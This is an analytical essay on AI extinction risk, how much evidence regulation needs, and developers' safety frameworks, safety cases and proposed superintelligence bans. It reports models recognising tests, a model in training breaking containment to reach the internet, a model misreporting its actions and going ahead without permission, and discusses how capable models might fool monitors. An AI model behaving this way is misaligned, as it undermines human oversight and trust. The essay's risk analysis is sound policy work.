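Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is about a 50% chance that AI systems smarter than people will kill everyone. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he doesn't mean the figure to be precise, but uses it to express that several basic disagreements about AI safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that development should be paused now.

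Irving argues that an AI system could kill everyone using only four kinds of skill. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them as hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. Irving regards these as very close to skills that companies deliberately train for. Researchers can measure each skill separately, so this mechanism is easier to examine than a general claim about superintelligence. But having all four skills doesn't show that a system could use them to kill everyone, including people who live far from any computer.

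His reason for expecting no decisive evidence is stronger. The models tested today are weaker than their supervisors in important ways. According to Reed's summary of an interview on the subject, existing experiments stop being informative once models become better than their supervisors. Reed adds that if an attempt to make a model more capable fails, developers can try again, but a serious failure to control one may be irreversible.

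MIRI similarly argues that you wouldn't learn much about whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching. Likewise, an AI system that can't take over may behave quite differently from one that can. MIRI concludes that people get only one proper test of a theory about how such systems behave, with human survival at stake.

This problem already affects ordinary testing. The Korea Times reports that newer models often do better than older ones on safety benchmarks. But Rodriguez reports that Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Good scores may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

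So good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, but neither they nor disagreement among experts is evidence of danger. If Irving's argument justified a pause by itself, it would justify one for any technology whose worst effects somebody expected to stay hidden. The separate evidence about goals and concealment makes the argument stronger for advanced AI.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (Homeland Security News Wire) argues that people should investigate frightening claims about AI with more discipline, because the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It gives the physicists working on the atomic bomb as an example. In 1942, they wondered whether an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that burned up the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce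 it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

That advice is sound, but the example also supports the other side. The people who wanted to set off the bomb did the calculation before the test. AI developers have no way to calculate whether a system smarter than its makers will obey them. If extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, the claim that such a system will be safe also needs evidence.

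Researchers may be able to learn more before the decisive moment. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, accepts that AI systems need to behave well in dangerous situations where developers can't safely test them. He suggests first making sure that models aren't faking good behaviour in safe situations, then studying how well that behaviour carries over to new ones. Researchers could practise by predicting how a model will behave in an unfamiliar but harmless situation and checking the result. Repeated success would be evidence against MIRI's figure of 90%, though it wouldn't prove that the move to dangerous situations is safe. Repeated failure would support the figure.

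### The argument against the checklist

The eight standards that came out of the collider and mirror-life cases give the argument a mixed result.

| What the argument needs | Result for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stated harm | Strong | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control |
| A mechanism | Strong for goals, untested for defeat | Agents have pursued unwanted aims, but none has tried to overpower humanity |
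| Why safeguards would fail | Mixed | Agents have escaped poor safeguards, and nobody knows how well good ones would hold |
| Reasons that don't condemn every technology | Strong | They apply only to systems that pursue goals and outdo people |
| Observations that would count against it | Weak | Good behaviour can look like deception |
| An answer to the strongest objection | Partial | MIRI explains why warnings might fail, but can't show that they will |
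| Scrutiny by people with no stake | Weak | Most of the prominent voices work in AI or campaign about it |
| The cost of the proposed measure | High for a ban, lower for preparations | A ban gives up superintelligence's benefits, and preparations mostly don't |

The argument is strongest at distinguishing advanced AI from other technologies. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it. Power lines, roof coatings and even mirror bacteria can't plan against people in this way. Someone could accept everything MIRI says and still welcome nearly every other new technology, as Yudkowsky does.

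The stated harm is clear too, but it differs from one argument to another, and each harm needs different evidence. Christiano warns of a takeover in which AI systems make the important decisions and people can't stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his argument, unlike MIRI's, doesn't require everyone to. A takeover is at least as likely as an extinction caused by one, and evidence for a takeover shouldn't automatically count as evidence for extinction.

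The argument has most difficulty meeting the standard that some observation should count against it. MIRI expects a dangerous system to behave well until it can seize power, so it can explain bad behaviour as a sign of the danger and good behaviour as concealment. Both explanations might be correct, but if every result confirms a theory, we can't use the results to find out whether it is true.

Its supporters could fix much of this by saying in advance which results would surprise them. For example, they could name a set of tasks on which a model surpasses its supervisors and predict how often it will cheat when it has no sign that anyone is watching. If models kept cheating less as they became more capable, and researchers could show that they weren't recognising the tests, supporters would have to lower their estimates of the danger. Critics should make predictions as well. Narayanan and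 Kapoor's view would be less plausible if agents kept escaping from environments that used all the ordinary safeguards they recommend.

Outside scrutiny is also weak. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists rarely examine warnings from AI company staff, treating them as authoritative because those people make the technology. The essay suggests that frightening predictions also flatter the industry by making its products seem immensely powerful. This is a reason to check insiders' claims rather than reject them, since insiders also see systems that nobody else can test, and some have resigned over what they saw.

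MIRI has a different kind of stake, because it has spent two decades arguing that this problem is extremely hard. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation connected with OpenAI, so his warning goes against an organisation he helps to oversee. That gives it somewhat more weight than a campaigner's warning, and the same was true of the warnings from biologists who had once hoped to make mirror life. He says a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if AI were developed as fast as possible, but he calls any such figure a subjective opinion and concedes that no quantitative model or reference class supports one.

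Acting against the danger could also do harm. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that they can build it safely, and thinks this could take generations. During such a ban, people might die whom better medicine would have saved, and governments would need great power to enforce it. According to an article in New Humanist, fear can lead democracies to use emergency powers and suspend freedoms that they later miss. To justify a ban this long, its supporters need good evidence for all four premises, and there is little evidence for the last one.

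MIRI also proposes a much less expensive measure, which it calls an off switch. Governments would find out who has the computers needed for the most advanced AI, keep that work in a limited number of monitored places, and agree on how to shut it down. They would not have to stop any of the work yet. An off switch could also help with lesser accidents, such as a swarm of agents attacking a company, so it would be worth having even if MIRI is wrong about extinction. The argument for it mainly requires evidence that AI systems sometimes act in ways their developers don't want and don't notice, and the break-ins of 2026 provided that evidence.

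## What standard of evidence have governments and developers applied to AI?

Before governments regulate AI, they have to decide how much evidence of danger they need. California faced that decision in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a legislative analysis that described the danger as coming from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

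Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that California needed an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. But he also wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't demanding proof. He was right about small models, but that was a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it.

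Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That was true in 2024, but the bill was mainly about future models, whose behavior nobody could have observed yet.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more careful position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. This is consistent with the threshold *p* > C/L insofar as a more committal policy usually gives up more, which raises C. But the threshold also depends on L, the loss averted. A fairly small probability could justify a highly committal policy if it might prevent human extinction. Their principle works best for choosing between measures against the same danger.

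### The charge of bias and delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that people who wait for strong evidence will neglect some dangers, because researchers don't study all dangers equally and companies don't disclose everything they find.

In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a model insults a social group, but models that have learned not to still show subtler prejudice in the words they associate with the group. AI companies do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

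This is good evidence that legislators have an incomplete picture, but it doesn't show that the missing part is alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected a bias in the other direction, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. A legislator who knows that the evidence is biased, but not in which direction, should try to get better evidence.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a good record can mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. But engineers had already found damaged seals on the booster rockets after several shuttle flights, and some argued against launching in cold weather. The people who approved the launch should have based their decision on the evidence from the seals rather than the number of safe landings.

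Casper and colleagues print a passage from Lofgren's letter beside earlier arguments for delay and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The earlier arguments come from a cancer doctor, who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

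The remarks sound alike, but an industry that wants to avoid regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous. As with Ruth's warnings, we learn almost nothing about the danger from such a request. The evidence that smoking was harmful was also stronger. A year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

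They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote the Bommasani article, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had business affiliations that it didn't list. Readers should have been told, but this doesn't make the principle about committal policies wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites the report's warning that AI systems might operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report leaves governments to decide how to respond.

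Casper and colleagues think some rules largely avoid the dilemma. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue the opposite for process rules, because these help people find out what the risks are.

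Their paper lists 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess their risks, allow outside assessments, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a model down. Governments would protect employees who report violations and set up institutes to study AI. In February 2025 the researchers judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine measures, and that the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a national AI institute.

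Without such duties, a company has reasons not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law requires every developer to document its risks, and courts can compare one developer's records with another's, then a developer's ignorance counts against it instead of protecting it. Arcuri saw the same advantage in making companies supply information about their products.

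An example with invented numbers shows why so little evidence is needed to justify reporting rules. Suppose a danger from AI would do $10 trillion of damage if it were real. Reporting rules would cost $50 million and give people a one in ten chance of catching it in time. Halting development would cost $500 billion and give them a one in two chance.

| Measure | Cost | Expected loss averted if the danger is real | Probability needed |
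|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $50 million | $1 trillion | 0.005% |
| Halt | $500 billion | $5 trillion | 10% |

A legislator who puts the danger at 1% should vote for the reporting rules and against the halt.

A process rule can, however, impose as heavy a burden as a ban. If a regulator requires ten years of air sampling before anyone may sell the glass-flake coating, the rule governs only how the maker proceeds, but it keeps the coating off houses as effectively as a ban. Casper and colleagues are right that process rules "usually" impose lighter burdens, but each rule still has to pass the test on the burden it imposes.

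They also address the worry that reporting rules will lead to heavier ones, arguing that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive. This is a good answer when the information is sound, but it is less comforting to a company that expects officials to misread a frightening report.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Newsom's later decisions fit the distinction well. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The act left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The evidence of catastrophic risk was still thin in 2025, but it was enough for a law that mostly requires disclosure. New York took a similar approach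 with its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI consists largely of procedures, but it also limits what companies may do. Those that sign it agree not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria for "acceptable", so a company with lenient criteria could follow the code without giving up much.

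OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet the Californian act and the European code. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models the company uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. These laws have therefore produced something the public can inspect. But such evidence helps only if the rules cover the stages where things go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face two months later began in a test environment, which the framework covers least because it mainly concerns released models.

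In 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model without passing a new law. According to Andrea Miotti's essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. President Donald Trump set up voluntary reviews of models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, officials used these controls to bar foreigners from using it, and the company had to disable both models.

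Bommasani and his co-authors could accept this as a severe restriction based on strong evidence, because officials had seen what the model could do to real systems and didn't need a theory about superintelligence.

### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though there is no scientific consensus on the size of that risk. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and the human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats. Experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, and extinction would be the greatest possible harm.

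If courts accepted this argument, governments could start from an existing duty instead of negotiating a new one. Druzin and colleagues point out that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty adopted in 2024, don't directly address extinction.

But they acknowledge that the legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was part of general international law. In 2011, judges at the international court for the law of the sea saw a trend toward making precaution part of customary law. That trend gives the argument some support, but much less than an established rule would.

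The argument also requires too little evidence. Almost any activity has an above-zero chance of leading to extinction, so a duty to act on every such chance is open to Manson's objection. The right to life offers a better standard. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets it as covering "reasonably foreseeable" threats, which excludes purely imaginary ones. Lawyers could argue that the break-ins of 2026 made some loss of control over AI foreseeable, though it would be harder to argue the same for extinction.

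Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. A state that funds research and makes companies report incidents has taken precautionary action, so the duty wouldn't settle the dispute between people who want incident reporting and people who want a ban.

The lawyer Jon Truby makes a more modest case for emergency planning. NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his argument that such planning is supported by states' duties to take due care, prevent harm to their neighbours and protect life. He wants a framework backed by the United Nations, with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. His argument doesn't depend on the status of the precautionary principle, and very little is lost if the plan is never needed.

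### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* quotes its condition that the ban stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Lifting the ban would also require strong public support. In the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, some signatories said they still wanted AI tools that help cure diseases.

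The statement puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and sets a higher standard than drug licensing, where a company has to satisfy a regulator but doesn't need a broad consensus among scientists. A few dissenters with good credentials could keep the ban in place for decades. The signatories would probably accept this, since no drug could kill everyone, as they fear superintelligence might.

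Scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe would also be difficult to reach in practice, because it can't be tested on a small scale first, as a drug can. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems, such as the experiments Carlsmith proposed. Marketing AI Institute reports an objection from the writer Dean Ball, who thinks the conditions would in practice lead to a global body that builds superintelligence itself. He calls giving sole control of it to governments, which already have armies and police, "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection is serious, but it applies only to one way of ending the ban.

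Miotti wants governments to pass a ban on superintelligence into law. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed "pacing" AI development, meaning slowing it down so that safety work can keep up. Miotti replied that approaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing to remove the threat. The MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain on 8 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced American legislation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders also wanted the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

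Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". This is reasonable if the next failure might be the last, as Irving fears. But Miotti is wrong to say that slowing down does nothing. A delay reduces the danger if researchers learn how to control these systems in the meantime, and only postpones it otherwise. His argument therefore depends on his claim that no technical solution is in sight, and a slowdown is one way to test that claim.

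In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues proposed an alternative, a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would build more capable systems slowly and share everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work. The plan would be better than a ban at producing evidence along the way, but it would also bring companies closer to what Miotti fears.

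### Definitions, lost benefits and China

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, so a ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He thinks governments should enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and fill any gaps with narrow rules.

He has a good point about definitions. A company has to know before it trains a model whether the model will be legal, and it can't determine that from a phrase like "smarter than everyone". But legislators set speed limits without a theory of dangerous driving, and they could likewise set a rough limit on AI that is easy to measure, accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and revise it. The proposal to rely on existing laws is weaker. Punishing a company after the fact, for example when its system hacks someone, works for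 harms that society survives but gives no protection against one that ends society.

The benefits lost under a ban are a stronger reason to be cautious about one. They are the best argument in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which attacks Miotti's case. But the essay also calls it a priority to develop independent experts who can monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Developers would have to produce evidence of safety to get that approval, so even this essay against a ban supports shifting part of the burden of proof to them.

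Raus's other main objection is that China would ignore a ban, leaving the United States defenceless. Trump takes a similar view. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as replying "Whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked about slowing down.

Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within some period. A worldwide ban would reduce the chance to zero, but an American ban would reduce it only to 45%, because development would continue elsewhere. The American ban would therefore avert a tenth as much danger. If the United States gave up as much under either ban, the danger would have to be ten times as probable to justify the American one.

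Miotti answers that an American ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter development anywhere. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. That is true if superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control it has a large interest in getting it first, so the argument persuades only governments that already accept the danger. They would also need a way to check that others were keeping the agreement.

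By October, more than 70 British parliamentarians had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) suggests that governments will intervene more readily once they treat AI as a security matter. This is plausible, since defence ministries routinely prepare for attacks that will probably never happen. But treating AI as a security matter adds no evidence that it is dangerous, and the same concern for security leads Trump to the opposite policy.

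### Acting on what nobody can rule out

AI companies adopted precautionary standards before most governments did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" model could create new ones. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development.

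OpenAI doesn't wait for proof that a model has reached a capability level before treating it as if it had. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out.

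The companies use "we can't rule it out" more narrowly than its literal meaning, which would cover any imaginable harm. They name a capability, test the model for it, and act when the results are too close to the threshold to be reassuring. This resembles the West German government's idea of precaution against risk. It is a sensible standard for safeguards, because restricting what a chatbot says about pathogens does little harm compared with an epidemic.

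OpenAI had to apply its standard at the higher level on 7 August 2026, when it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the evidence was preliminary. The company still paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for the results developers want) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

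The new safeguards required monitoring software to watch Astra whenever it used tools, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under this rule, staff needed evidence of safety to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that many other uses of Astra stayed paused until they could move to more secure systems.

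On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it to customers with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. The Critical rating therefore led to safeguards and a short delay rather than a ban. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether that was enough, because OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk under the framework. OpenAI bears the burden of persuasion but, even with a board committee overseeing the decision, it mainly has to persuade itself.

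The standard also covers only dangers someone has thought to list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. When staff used it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This worked because the failures were small enough to learn from.

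### When a pledge to pause depends on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes a similar exception, under which the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

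The reasoning resembles the objection to an American ban. One company's pause prevents little if others go ahead, and the most careful company may lose its influence. But every company can say this about the rest. The exception also makes the standard depend on competitors' progress as well as the evidence, even though the model is just as dangerous whether or not a competitor is close behind. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would do the same. If several companies share this view, they need an agreement more than further evidence.

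OpenAI paused again, without an agreement. On 20 September a model in training bypassed the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without asking permission.

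In these two cases OpenAI acted on misbehaviour it had seen, which is a weaker test of precaution than acting on a suspicion. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also said the cancelled model wouldn't have been good for users, and a business has ordinary reasons not to sell a product like that. The 11-day stop is better evidence that the company will accept a loss for safety, because it affected models OpenAI still wanted to build.

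### What a safety case has to show

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release. In a safety case, the developer has to state a claim, the conditions under which it holds, and how the evidence supports it. For the glass-flake coating, the maker might claim that people living under a coated roof breathe in less than a stated amount of glass.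 Air samples would be evidence, but the maker would also have to explain why samples from a calm week in May are relevant to a storm in November.

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to give a positive reason to think that going ahead is safe, and a lack of bad results isn't enough. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, by contrast, a developer takes extra care when tests suggest that a model might be dangerous.

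The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the company wants developers to do during training:

- **Alignment.** Avoid rewarding models for cheating, and penalise them when they try it. Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop if this passes a set level.
- **Containment.** Use partly trained versions of the model to attack the barriers around it, and fix the gaps they find.
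- **Monitoring.** Watch the agents live, pause a run automatically when something looks wrong, and keep records that no agent can alter.

These are sensible practices, but a developer still has to show that together they make an escape unlikely enough. Suppose each of the three layers would fail one time in 20. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in 8,000 times. But a model clever enough to defeat the barriers may also be clever enough to hide its intentions and fool the monitors. If there is even a 1% chance that the model can do all of this, the risk is at least 1 in 100, about 80 times as high. Developers have to address that possibility directly in the safety case, and they have less evidence about it than about any other part.

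OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would be a great improvement.

By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its own safety group and a board committee may review the decisions. An outside reviewer would make the reviews more convincing, for the same reason that Ord and colleagues wanted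 separate teams to attack each other's arguments about colliders.

### Limits on superintelligence from the people building it

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded in November by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

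On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

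| | Statement of October 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Developers may continue up to an agreed threshold |
| What they must show to go further | That development will be safe and controllable | That their safeguards are sufficient, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
| Who must be persuaded | Scientists broadly, and the public | Not settled |

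Both proposals would make developers supply the evidence, whereas in 2024 opponents of SB 1047 wanted the bill's supporters to supply it. The two proposals differ greatly in how much a developer would have to prove. A company might show that it can monitor a model long before scientists agree that the model is safe.

OpenAI said that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind their rivals. That would remove the main reason for the exceptions in its own framework and Anthropic's. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint standards body for early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development a few hours before OpenAI's post. Anthropic had also delayed the first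 stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. In its post, OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. Such a threshold partly answers Raus's complaint that nobody can say where superintelligence begins, because a duty can apply from a set score even if that score doesn't define intelligence.

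Perplexity has weaknesses as a legal limit, however. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
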